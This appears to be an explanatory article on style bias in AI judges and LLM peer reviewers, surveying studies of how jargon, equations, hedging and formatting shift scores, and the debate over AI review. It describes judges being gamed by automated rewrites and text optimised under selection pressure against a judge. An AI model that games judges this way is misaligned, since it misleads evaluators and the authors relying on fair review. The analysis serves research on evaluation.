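# How jargon, equations and confident wording sway AI judges and paper reviewers

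## Language models as graders and reviewers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM judge is an LLM asked to score a text, rank it against others, or accept or reject it. An AI reviewer is an LLM judge that takes a research paper and returns a review with scores. Judges cost far less than human markers and can grade open-ended writing, unlike older automatic measures that counted the words a text shared with a reference answer. It is less certain that their scores reflect the content. A paper full of technical terms, equations and confident sentences may score higher than a plain account of the same work. Style bias is a change in score caused by presentation while the substance stays the same.

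### What a judge receives and returns

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure in one line:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the text being judged and $C$ is its context, mostly instructions and criteria. The sign $\oplus$ joins the two into a single input, $P_{LLM}$ is the model, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting evaluation. The formula does not separate what $x$ claims from how $x$ is worded. The model produces the evaluation by continuing the combined input, so any "perhaps", heading or Greek letter in the text can in principle change the evaluation.

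The AI reviewer built for the experiments in *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a language model can review a paper. The researchers instructed the model to act as a reviewer for a leading machine-learning conference and to judge strictly on the content provided, using four criteria: soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. They gave it the paper's text, including figure captions but not author names, appendices or the figures themselves. The model then wrote short summaries of strengths and weaknesses, made suggestions, marked each criterion from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 1 to 10. The instructions defined an overall rating of 4 as marginally below the acceptance threshold and a 5 as a borderline or weak accept, so the researchers set the cutoff for acceptance at 4.5.

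Other judges answer a yes-or-no question about the text, or choose the better of two texts, often with a tie as a third option. Gu and colleagues report that judges agree with people more closely when comparing two texts than when scoring one. A score is still necessary when the absolute mark matters, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives student feedback and rubric-based grading as examples.

Judges have four main uses. One is scoring benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare AI systems. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge receives the problem, a reference solution and the candidate answer. It awards up to 100 points, 90 of them for the steps required in a German legal opinion. A second use is training, where the judge's score serves as the reward that a model learns to increase, especially on tasks with no answer key. One judge in *Examining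 Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) returns only an integer from 0 to 9.

A judge can also choose among research ideas. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) points out that nobody can measure an idea's quality by running it. Developers of idea-generating systems therefore rely on a judge's ratings of novelty and quality. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) has judges compare ideas in pairs on novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness. In *Rehearse* (2026), the judge predicts which proposed changes to a machine-learning experiment will help most. It compares five candidates in pairs and sees each of the ten pairs in both orders, because a candidate's position can sway the choice. Only the top few candidates are then run. The judge's mistakes are hard to notice because no one learns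 how the discarded candidates would have performed.

Language models also peer-review papers, a use that *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes as having reached production scale in 2026.

### Substance and formal trappings

The substance of a text is what it claims, together with the evidence and reasoning that support the claim. Formal trappings are features that signal rigour without supplying it, such as jargon, needless equations, citations, heavy formatting and assured wording. Take an invented study of school quizzes, reported plainly:

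> Forty pupils took a short quiz after each lesson for a month, and forty others did not. On the final test, marked out of 100, the quizzed pupils averaged 3 points more. With groups this small, the gap may be due to chance.

And the same study, dressed up:

> We introduce Retrieval-Driven Pedagogical Consolidation (RDPC). Let $Q$ and $C$ denote the treated and control cohorts, $|Q| = |C| = 40$, and let $y_i \in [0, 100]$ be the terminal assessment score of learner $i$. Following a one-month regimen of post-instructional retrieval probes, the consolidation differential is
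>
> $$\Delta = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q} y_i - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} y_i = 3.$$
>
> At the present cohort cardinality, $\Delta$ remains statistically compatible with zero.

The equation defines the difference between two averages, which "averaged 3 points more" already conveys, and "RDPC" means giving quizzes. The version with the equation and jargon adds no pupils, measurements or arguments, so a judge assessing substance should give both versions the same marks for soundness and evidence and, if anything, prefer the plain one for clarity.

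*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) offers a more exact way to define "substance". It models a paper as a chain of support and treats soundness as independent of how convincing the paper is. A finding is sound only if sound conclusions together support it, and each conclusion needs the same support from sound results. Each result needs a method that follows good practice and could plausibly have produced it. By this definition, the notation in the quiz study doesn't affect soundness, because it leaves every link in the chain unchanged. Confident wording is also superficial, but only if it leaves the strength of the claim unchanged. If the dressed-up version had replaced its last sentence with a statement that quizzes clearly raise attainment, it would have claimed more than a study of eighty pupils can support, and a lower mark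 would have been right.

The boundary is harder to find in real papers, where precise terms and equations are often signs of good work, and a judge that ignored such features would lose useful information. An equation can make clear whether "average" means the mean or the median. A technical term can replace a paragraph of explanation and show that the author knows the earlier literature, and a well-placed "may" can show the limits of the evidence.

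There is some evidence that writing style can indicate a paper's quality, and that this link can change quickly. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the complexity of preprint abstracts with a readability index based on sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a proxy for quality. Among papers that showed no sign of LLM help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published. Among LLM-assisted papers the relation reversed, and referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. The researchers' explanation is that polished prose used to take effort, and so was a sign of care, until software made it nearly effortless. The study is observational, and its detection of LLM help is imperfect. Publication is also a doubtful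 measure of quality here, because the referees who decided on it may have responded to the style themselves. Still, the result makes it unlikely that any fixed adjustment for complex writing would be correct, because the same wording can be a fair clue to quality in one paper and misleading in another.

### Three ways to look for style bias

The easiest method is to measure the style of existing texts and check whether it correlates with their scores. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, did this for 99,277 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research quality. They correlated each abstract's length and readability indices with scores from ChatGPT, most of which were averages of five separate requests. Such a correlation doesn't by itself show that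 style sways ChatGPT, since difficult research may simply need longer words, so they ran the same correlations with human experts' scores. If complexity merely accompanied quality, both sets of scores should correlate with it about equally, but in many fields ChatGPT's correlated more strongly.

That comparison has its own weakness, because the official marks for individual articles no longer exist. The researchers instead gave each article its department's average mark, and this imprecision weakens any correlation. They also had individual marks for 500 articles in each of six health and life science fields, all estimated by Thelwall himself, and the gap between ChatGPT and the human marks appeared there too. The study covers a large number of real texts but cannot establish cause, as Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge, because articles with complex abstracts also differ in topic, method and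 other ways.

To separate the effect of wording from that of content, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had an LLM rewrite 504 submissions to the 2026 round of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Half of the submissions had been accepted and half rejected. The LLM produced pairs of versions of each paper. One pair differed in the range of vocabulary and phrasing that linguists associate with native and non-native writers of English. Another pair differed in confidence. The tentative versions had 13.6 hedges (words such as "may" or "suggests") per thousand words, while the assured ones had 0.8 and used more boosters (words such as "clearly"). An AI reviewer then scored each version without seeing the other one in the pair. Because both versions came from the same paper, any systematic difference in scores must come from the rewriting.

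Whether the effect comes from style alone depends on how well the rewriting preserved the content. The researchers checked this with several automatic measures, and similarity to the original was close to its maximum throughout. A stricter test of factual consistency gave 0.965 out of 1 for the assured versions and 0.895 for the tentative ones. Leaving hedges and boosters out of the comparison raised the tentative figure only to 0.935. One sample passage shows why the remaining difference is hard to remove. The assured text describes a method as "preserving" a paper's content, while the tentative text describes it as "seeking to preserve" that content, which a careful reader could fairly take as a smaller claim.

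If a rewrite makes no difference, the change may have been too slight for any judge to detect. To test this, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the reviewers to give substantial weight to writing style and reran the comparison between native and non-native versions. Originally, GPT-5.5 favoured the native version on 1.2 papers for every one where it favoured the non-native version. With the instruction, that ratio rose to 6.8. For GLM4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, it went from 1.1 to 1.0. GLM4.7's original indifference to native phrasing is therefore weaker evidence than GPT-5.5's, because the instruction did not move it towards the native version as expected.

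For judges that choose between two texts, the equivalent is a pair with identical content, where "tie" is the correct answer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used answers written once as plain prose and once with Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type). Formatting can help a reader, so preferring it is not necessarily an error. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five LLM judges chose it in 73 to 97 percent of cases. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the comparison with people is the only part of this design that can distinguish a bias from a reasonable preference.

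Researchers can also do the opposite of a rewrite by damaging a paper's substance, leaving its presentation alone, and seeing whether the review changes. Dycke and Gurevych had an LLM break one link in a paper's chain of support, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. They then compared reviews of the original and altered papers on score, share of positive remarks and attention to soundness. As a control, they made edits that should not matter, such as switching between British and American spelling or moving the tables to the end. Zubeldia and colleagues checked more directly whether the review pointed out the error. They put 357 errors at three levels of severity into 30 recent preprints, and had every system review clean copies too, to detect any that found errors by objecting to everything.

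Tests that plant errors in papers are limited by the quality of those errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) used 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first batch was so basic that the models caught them at once, and making the replacements required deleting information as well as altering it. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a manual audit of 40 planted errors found that 33 were valid, 5 were ambiguous and 2 were not errors. Zubeldia and colleagues note that their mix of errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally, and that their test leaves out novelty and significance.

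A model that misses a planted flaw may just be poor at algebra, so the miss doesn't show that style swayed it. It could also catch every wrong sign and still add half a point for confident prose. Rewriting a paper in a different style and checking whether its score changes can reveal that bias, but a judge that gave every paper a 6 would pass this test and still be useless. A judge therefore needs to do well on both tests.

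### Measuring a difference

In a made-up example, an AI reviewer scores two versions of the same paper five times each, one worded plainly and the other confidently. A score above 4.5 means acceptance.

| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Assured | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.0 |

The score shift is the difference between the means, here 0.6 points in favour of the assured version. Scores also vary when the same text is graded repeatedly, because a model normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates. This repeat-to-repeat noise is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, which is about 0.63 for the two rows together. With five runs per version, the standard error of the shift is about 0.4, so this paper alone is weak evidence that the wording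 changed the score. If 500 papers showed the same average shift and the same noise, with one run per version, the standard error would be about 0.04 and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

Some models score the same paper much less consistently than others. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models each review ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of the scores was about 0.5 points for four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.85 for GLM4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

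A decision flips when two versions of a paper fall on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold. The decision on the invented paper flips when the mean scores are compared, and in runs 1 and 4 when each run is compared separately. But the plain version also crossed the threshold between runs 1 and 2 with no change in wording, so a count of flips includes noise as well as the effect of style. The imbalance between flips in the two directions is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 7.5 percent of the ICLR papers only in the native-style version and 8.5 percent only in the non-native one, so 16 percent of decisions flipped with no visible bias. Flips can also be too rare to reveal a bias. Qwen3 VL scored the assured version higher on 36 percent of papers and the tentative one higher on 10 percent, yet almost no decisions flipped because its average scores were near 8, far above the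 threshold.

The preference ratio is the number of papers on which one version scores higher, divided by the number on which the other does. If the confident version wins on 40 papers out of 100, the plain one wins on 10, and 50 are ties, the ratio is 4. An unbiased judge should have a ratio near 1. Ties aren't counted, so 4 wins against 1 with 95 ties also gives a ratio of 4, and the ratio means little without the win percentages. It also doesn't reflect the size of each score difference.

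All these measures record which version scored higher, which matters a great deal when the judge is noisy. At a standard deviation of 0.63, two scores for the same unchanged text would differ by about 0.7 points on average, so the size of a gap alone can look like bias where there is none. Ignoring direction, GLM4.7's scores for the native and non-native versions of a paper differed by 1.29 points on average, and its scores for the assured and tentative versions differed by a similar 1.36. But the native versions averaged 6.2 and the non-native versions 6.1, while the assured versions averaged 6.1 and the tentative versions 5.3.

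## Three views on whether their judgement can be trusted

Researchers disagree about whether AI reviewers are fit for use. Some argue that AI should not write reviews until it passes tests that it currently fails. Others have evidence that AI reviews are already better than those of well-paid experts. A third group sees style bias as a measurable fault that better design can reduce. Part of the disagreement arises because "review" covers both helping authors improve a paper and helping an editor or conference decide whether to publish it.

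### AI should not write reviews yet

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for automating peer review. The system must preserve the range of expert opinion that several reviewers provide, and it must resist gaming, meaning that authors can't easily raise their scores without improving the science. They argue that current AI reviewers meet neither condition. Even if a system met both, they think it wouldn't be ready to take over until the research community had settled who is accountable for bad decisions. They think AI could still help with tasks such as spotting invented references, where a person can quickly check the result.

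Their evidence on gaming is that a single automated rewrite, with no new experiments, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Their evidence on diversity comes from all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. A detector had labelled 21 percent of these reviews as fully AI-generated. They turned each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar wording and meaning close together. They then compared pairs of embeddings on a similarity scale where 1 means that both point in the same direction. Pairs of reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if both were fully AI-generated and 0.467 if both had some human input. That gap is 0.29 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap heavily, but it appeared in all 21 of the conference's subject areas.

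The researchers found a much larger gap when they generated new AI reviews for 60 randomly chosen ICLR papers. Two human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, against 0.882 for two AI reviews, a gap of 1.47 standard deviations. For reviews of different papers, the average was 0.470 for people, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. The AI reviewers also reused stock questions. Claude's most common phrase, "how does the method handle", appeared in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1 percent. All the AI reviews came from one prompt, so more varied prompts might have produced more varied reviews.

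The AI reviewers' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15), where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The AI reviewers gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for people. Human reviewers often disagree with each other, so a low correlation with their scores does not by itself show that the AI reviewers failed. Baumann and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, in which roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers.

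They therefore also tested which scores better predicted the conference's final decisions, using the 8,015 papers that had at least one human and one AI-generated review. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every accepted paper outscored every rejected one. Human scores predicted the decisions better, with an AUC of 0.822 compared with 0.710 for AI scores.

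This comparison favours the human scores in two ways. The people who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have given less weight to any that looked machine-written. If so, the AUC partly measures how much the reviews influenced decisions rather than how accurate they were. Only about a fifth of the reviews were AI-generated, so a paper's average human score is probably based on more reviews, and therefore less noisy, than its average AI score. The AI scores were a poorer guide to the conference's decisions, but this doesn't establish that they were worse at identifying good papers.

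### Why shared errors matter

People who favour AI reviewers can point out that human reviewers are biased and inconsistent. Baumann and colleagues agree, but reply that human errors are spread over people with different expertise, so the errors partly cancel when a conference combines several reviews. Models trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes, and adding more models doesn't remove a shared mistake.

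A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each of $n$ reviewers has a typical error of $\sigma$ points, and that the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error of their average score is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 point and the errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), averaging four reviewers halves the error to 0.5 points. If $\rho$ is 0.5, averaging four reviewers only reduces it to 0.79, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.71. If every reviewer has the same bias, such as adding half a point for confident prose, averaging doesn't reduce that bias, however many reviews a conference collects.

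Baumann and colleagues apply the same reasoning to gaming reviews. A trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next, and authors rarely know who will read their paper. But a rewrite that one model rates highly tends to be rated highly by others, so every author can use the same method on every submission.

The argument assumes that AI reviewers agree because they make the same errors. Accurate reviewers would also agree, so the correlation of 0.49 could come from shared errors, real differences in quality between papers, or both. Baumann and colleagues say that no objective measure of a paper's quality exists, which makes it hard to show that AI reviewers are less biased than people, and equally hard to show that they are more biased. The argument also assumes that human errors differ from person to person. If most human reviewers are also impressed by unnecessary equations,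 averaging their scores won't remove that bias either.

### Do AI reviews repeat each other?

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) points out a further weakness in the similarity figures. The similarity of two whole reviews depends on both wording and content, so a high value doesn't establish that they raise the same problems. Gusev instead had a language model list the criticisms in each review and match those that identified the same problem in the same part of the paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises six problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is one sixth, or about 17 percent.

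At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0 percent in the 2026 round to 21.3 percent in the 2027 round. Gusev also used a detector to flag reviews that a language model had probably written or edited. Two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 in 2026–2027. In five sets of journal reviews, the gap was 5.4 points.

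Similar prose might make criticisms easier for the matching model to pair, so Gusev had a model reword human reviews written before 2023 without changing their criticisms. This raised the overlap by only 0.5 to 0.9 points, so wording can explain only part of the gap. Reviews from before ChatGPT that scored high on the same detector showed no comparable gap, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise merely because the detector picks out people who tend to make common criticisms with or without AI.

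These results support Baumann and colleagues' claim that AI reduces the diversity of reviews, though the loss so far is modest. Three reviews of an ICLR paper raised 19.9 distinct problems on average in the 2026 round and 19.0 in the 2027 round. Flagged reviews don't account for the whole change, because the overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent, though some of those may have involved AI that the detector missed. The detector also flagged 39.5 percent of human reviews that a model had polished, so Gusev's figures don't show which reviews AI wrote and which it only polished.

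How far AI reviewers can be trusted may depend heavily on whether they join human reviewers or replace them. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1 percent of the points that a given human reviewer had made, similar to the 25.8 percent that a second human raised. About a quarter of the AI criticisms resembled nothing that any human had written. AI reviews overlap more with each other, so a panel of only AI reviewers would raise a less diverse set of criticisms.

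### AI reviews are already better than good human ones

Most comparisons set AI against ordinary referees, who are usually unpaid and short of time. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) sought stronger human competition by using reviews from rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Experts in the field choose a reviewer from another university, who doesn't learn the author's name. The service pays reviewers well and tells them that good reviews are likely to bring them more work. It asks them to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice.

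The study covered all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026, which had 134 human reviews because ten papers had two. The papers included statistical studies, mathematical models and purely qualitative work. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey a week after receiving their review, 88 percent rated its quality as high or very high. Former editors of major journals told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

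Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the anonymised paper, the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no outside tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt designed for it and access to web search, which it used an average of 12.4 times per review. King and Worthington wrote that prompt before any judging and never adjusted it in response to the judges' scores.

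The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company, so no model graded its own developer's work. For each paper, it first decided which of seven areas were relevant: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It then compared the two reviews overall and in each relevant area, and rated each review from 0 to 10. GPT-5.5 made every comparison in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

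Claude's review won all 132 pairs that had a consistent winner. In the other two pairs, the choice changed with the order of the reviews. Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper, gives the results by area. Claude won every decided comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99 percent on figures and tables, and 92 percent on each of the other three. Its average rating was 8.7, against 6.0 for the human reviews. The gap was especially wide on sources, at 9.55 against 4.73, but much of that gap came from web search. Without web search, Claude won only 62 percent of the comparisons on sources.

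Three former journal editors also each compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews side by side. They didn't know who had written the reviews, and Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, adds that they didn't know one of each pair came from an AI model. The editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. They agreed with each other 80 percent of the time and with GPT-5.5 87 percent of the time.

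King and Worthington also checked whether the reviews were correct. They split the human reviews and the matched AI reviews into separate claims about the paper, hid their sources, and had a model compare each claim with the manuscript. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, such as when a reviewer complained of a missing test that the paper reported. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports 152 errors in 956 assessments of human claims (15.9 percent) and 57 in 1,039 for Claude (5.5 percent). When people rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 87, and in the other three the model had wrongly faulted Claude. None of the 651 works that Claude cited with a checkable identifier was invented.

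### Could polished prose explain the result?

The two main comparisons are the most open to style bias. GPT-5.5 made its overall choice from the reviews alone, and the editors had not read the papers. A judge who has not read the paper can tell whether a criticism is specific, plausible and well worded, but usually not whether it is right. King and Worthington recognised this risk and ran several further tests.

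In one test, Claude rewrote all 134 human reviews in the style of an AI review while keeping their arguments. If GPT-5.5 had been rewarding that style, the rewritten reviews should have done better, but none of them won and their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87. Length did not explain the result either, since Claude's review won all 44 pairs in which the two reviews were about equally long. When GPT-5.5 also had the full manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

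Checking individual claims is the measure least open to style bias, because a false statement about a paper stays false however well the reviewer phrases it. But a cautious reviewer could get a low error rate while giving little useful advice, because vague claims are hard to contradict and claims the model couldn't verify counted toward the total but not as errors. The error rate also leaves out real flaws the reviewer missed.

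The area ratings reward breadth more than polish. Human reviews averaged only 2.95 for figures and tables, and many did not mention the figures at all, while Claude's reviews averaged 7.57. An expert who spent two pages on one serious problem with the theory would score badly on figures and tables, though the author might find that review more useful than a long list of smaller points. But rapidPeer had asked its reviewers to be comprehensive, so some credit for breadth is fair.

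Together, the tests make it unlikely that polished prose accounts for most of Claude's lead. It is less clear how far the result extends. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) relays criticisms from other academics: almost all the papers were quantitative, a language model had generated the areas of comparison, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Erz still thinks that language models are excellent at reviewing, and uses them on drafts before showing the drafts to colleagues.

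King and Worthington cite two other recent studies that compared human and AI reviews of the same journal manuscripts. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The results could differ because AI reviews read better than they are, since the first study examined the points raised and the second relied on editors' impressions. But the studies also covered different journals and used different models, and the Harvard study's check of individual claims is evidence against this explanation.

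The Harvard results concern a reviewer's first job, helping authors. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard, and King and Worthington did not study publication decisions or whether authors' revisions improved their papers. They also did not test whether Claude would judge the same paper more favourably if its wording were more impressive. An AI reviewer could give excellent advice and still add half a point for confident prose, so King and Worthington's findings and those of Baumann and colleagues on gaming could both be right. Turner also separates advice from judgement. He thinks AI can do much of the work of improving papers, but that an accountable person should decide what a field reads.

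The age of the models may explain some of the remaining conflict. The ICLR 2026 reviews date from 2025, and many probably came from reviewers who pasted a paper into a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer and ran at its highest reasoning setting. King and Worthington had expected mixed results because earlier models had done worse. Baumann and colleagues answer that progress would be welcome but does not justify deploying a system before it passes the tests.

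### Style bias is a fault that engineering can reduce

The third view is a working assumption among people who build and test AI judges. They reason that anyone can measure style bias by giving a judge two versions of the same text, and that a measurable fault can become a target for improvement. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to a stylistic fault in the AI reviews from the pilot at AAAI-26, another large AI conference. It describes their excessive length as straightforward to fix with tighter limits.

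Differences between models suggest that automated judges can avoid style bias. One of the five judges in Soumik's test did not share the others' strong preference for formatting. Instructions can also affect the bias, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues found when they strengthened GPT-5.5's preference for native-sounding English by telling it to weigh style. The opposite instruction might weaken such a bias, at least in models that, unlike GLM4.7, respond to such instructions.

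The system built around a model can also make a large difference to the quality of its reviews. On a benchmark of 78 papers, 95.5 percent of the criticisms made by CMU Paper Reviewer, an AI reviewing system, held up, against 59.8 and 57.6 percent for two other public systems. CMU's system made fewer criticisms, 4.7 per paper against 11.1 and 18.6, and a reviewer can raise the share that hold up by leaving out anything doubtful. The comparison shows that engineering can cut the number of bad criticisms, but it didn't test whether style affected the reviews.

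Shared errors look less damaging from this point of view. If every copy of a model adds half a point for confident prose, developers can measure the error once and correct it in every review the model writes. No one can retrain thousands of human referees that way. But the correction has to stay accurate as writing habits change, and the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found in AI-assisted papers makes it doubtful that any fixed penalty on complex writing would.

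### The questions that divide them

Six questions separate these positions, and evidence can help with each of them.

- Does complexity itself earn marks? Papers with long words, technical terms and equations may score well because they contain better research. If so, there is less to correct, and removing the preference could make judges worse.
- Does wording alone change the score of an otherwise identical paper? Baumann and colleagues' case on gaming depends on this. Engineers also need to know whether the effect has the same direction in different models, because a correction for one may harm another.
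- Can good presentation hide flaws? King and Worthington showed that Claude made few false criticisms. They didn't measure how many genuine errors it missed, or whether it missed more of them in well-written papers.
- Are human reviewers any better? The shared-error argument is much weaker if people fall for the same features as AI, since their errors would not cancel either.
- What happens under selection pressure, when someone tries many versions of a text and keeps the one with the highest score? The authors in the Harvard study wrote their drafts for human readers. A bias that makes little difference to such papers could matter far more once authors, or training software, begin to aim at the judge.
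- Do corrections work? A useful one must reduce the credit for style without weakening the judge's ability to recognise good research, and it must keep working when models and writing habits change.

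## Whether long words, technical terms and equations go with higher scores

Papers with longer words and sentences tend to get higher marks from AI models, and in many fields this tendency is stronger than among human experts. It is much less clear whether the wording causes the higher marks, because papers with complex wording also differ in topic and method. In machine learning, technical terms seem to matter less than other long words. There is hardly any direct evidence about equations.

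### How a readability index works

The usual measure is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the American school grade a reader must have reached to follow a text. It depends only on the average length of the sentences and of the words:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Take two invented sentences about the same result:

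> Pupils who took a quiz each day did better on the final test.

> Learners undergoing daily retrieval assessment demonstrated superior terminal examination performance.

The plain sentence has 13 words and 16 syllables, so its grade is 5.07 + 14.52 − 15.59 = 4.0, about the level of a nine-year-old. The other sentence has 10 words and 33 syllables, so its grade is 3.90 + 38.94 − 15.59 = 27.25, which is above any school grade. Because this sentence is shorter, its longer words account for the whole increase. Real abstracts mix long and short words and score much lower.

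The index doesn't measure meaning. "Photosynthesis" and "utilisation" both have five syllables, so they raise the grade equally, although a biologist often needs the first word and almost anyone could replace the second with "use". The index also can't measure how difficult an equation is.

### ChatGPT and the UK research assessment

Kousha and Thelwall ran the largest study of readability and AI scores, using 99,277 articles from the UK's 2021 assessment. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, all from OpenAI, scored each article from 1 (nationally relevant) to 4 (world leading). Each model was given only the title and abstract, along with the human assessors' instructions. The researchers averaged the three models' scores because an earlier study had found that this combination ranked articles most like the experts did. All three models are now old, and two are small, cheap versions.

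Kousha and Thelwall used rank correlations, which compare the order of two lists. A value of 1 means that the scores rank the abstracts in exactly the order of their complexity, and −1 means the reverse order. For the six health and life science fields, they could compare ChatGPT with individual human marks on 500 articles per field, as well as with departmental averages on the full set. The correlations with the Flesch–Kincaid grade were:

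| Field | ChatGPT, 500 articles | Human marks, same 500 | ChatGPT, all articles | Departmental averages, all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical Medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 | 0.353 | 0.069 |
| Public Health | 0.218 | 0.037 | 0.185 | 0.003 |
| Allied Health Professions | 0.291 | 0.072 | 0.285 | 0.071 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 | 0.244 | 0.057 |
| Biological Sciences | 0.058 | 0.019 | 0.113 | 0.013 |
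| Agriculture | 0.342 | 0.168 | 0.322 | 0.177 |

The paper prints these figures under a caption for syllables per word and the syllable figures under the Flesch–Kincaid caption, but the two captions are almost certainly swapped. The paper's text gives 0.329 and 0.124 as the Flesch–Kincaid correlations for Clinical Medicine, and 0.220 and 0.039 as the correlations for syllables per word. Its later figures for Biological Sciences also fit this reading.

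With 500 articles, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.09 in either direction. Chance could therefore explain the gap in Biological Sciences, but the gap in Clinical Medicine is too wide. Squaring the correlations shows that complexity accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's ranking of the medical articles and 1.5 percent of the variation in the human ranking. The human scores in this comparison are Thelwall's own estimates, so the gap partly depends on one person's judgment.

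The departmental averages avoid that problem but hide differences between articles from the same department. In Psychology, the human correlation drops from 0.137 with individual marks to 0.057 with departmental averages, while in Allied Health Professions it hardly changes. Kousha and Thelwall conclude that the averages are a usable substitute, but the averages probably somewhat exaggerate the gap between ChatGPT and the experts. In Clinical Medicine, the gap is 0.205 with individual marks and 0.284 with averages.

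Counting only statistically significant results, ChatGPT's scores rose with the grade level in 23 of the assessment's 34 fields and fell in one, while the experts' averages rose in 9 and fell in 6. The correlation was 0.215 for ChatGPT and 0.073 for the experts in Engineering, and 0.212 and 0.083 in Chemistry. The experts' correlation was negative in Modern Languages and Linguistics (−0.163), Philosophy (−0.112) and English (−0.109). Averaging can shrink a correlation towards zero but wouldn't normally reverse its direction, so the departments with higher marks in these subjects probably did submit plainer abstracts.

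Abstracts with more syllables per word also got higher ChatGPT scores in 28 fields, including Philosophy (0.211) and History (0.190), where the experts showed little sign of preferring longer words.

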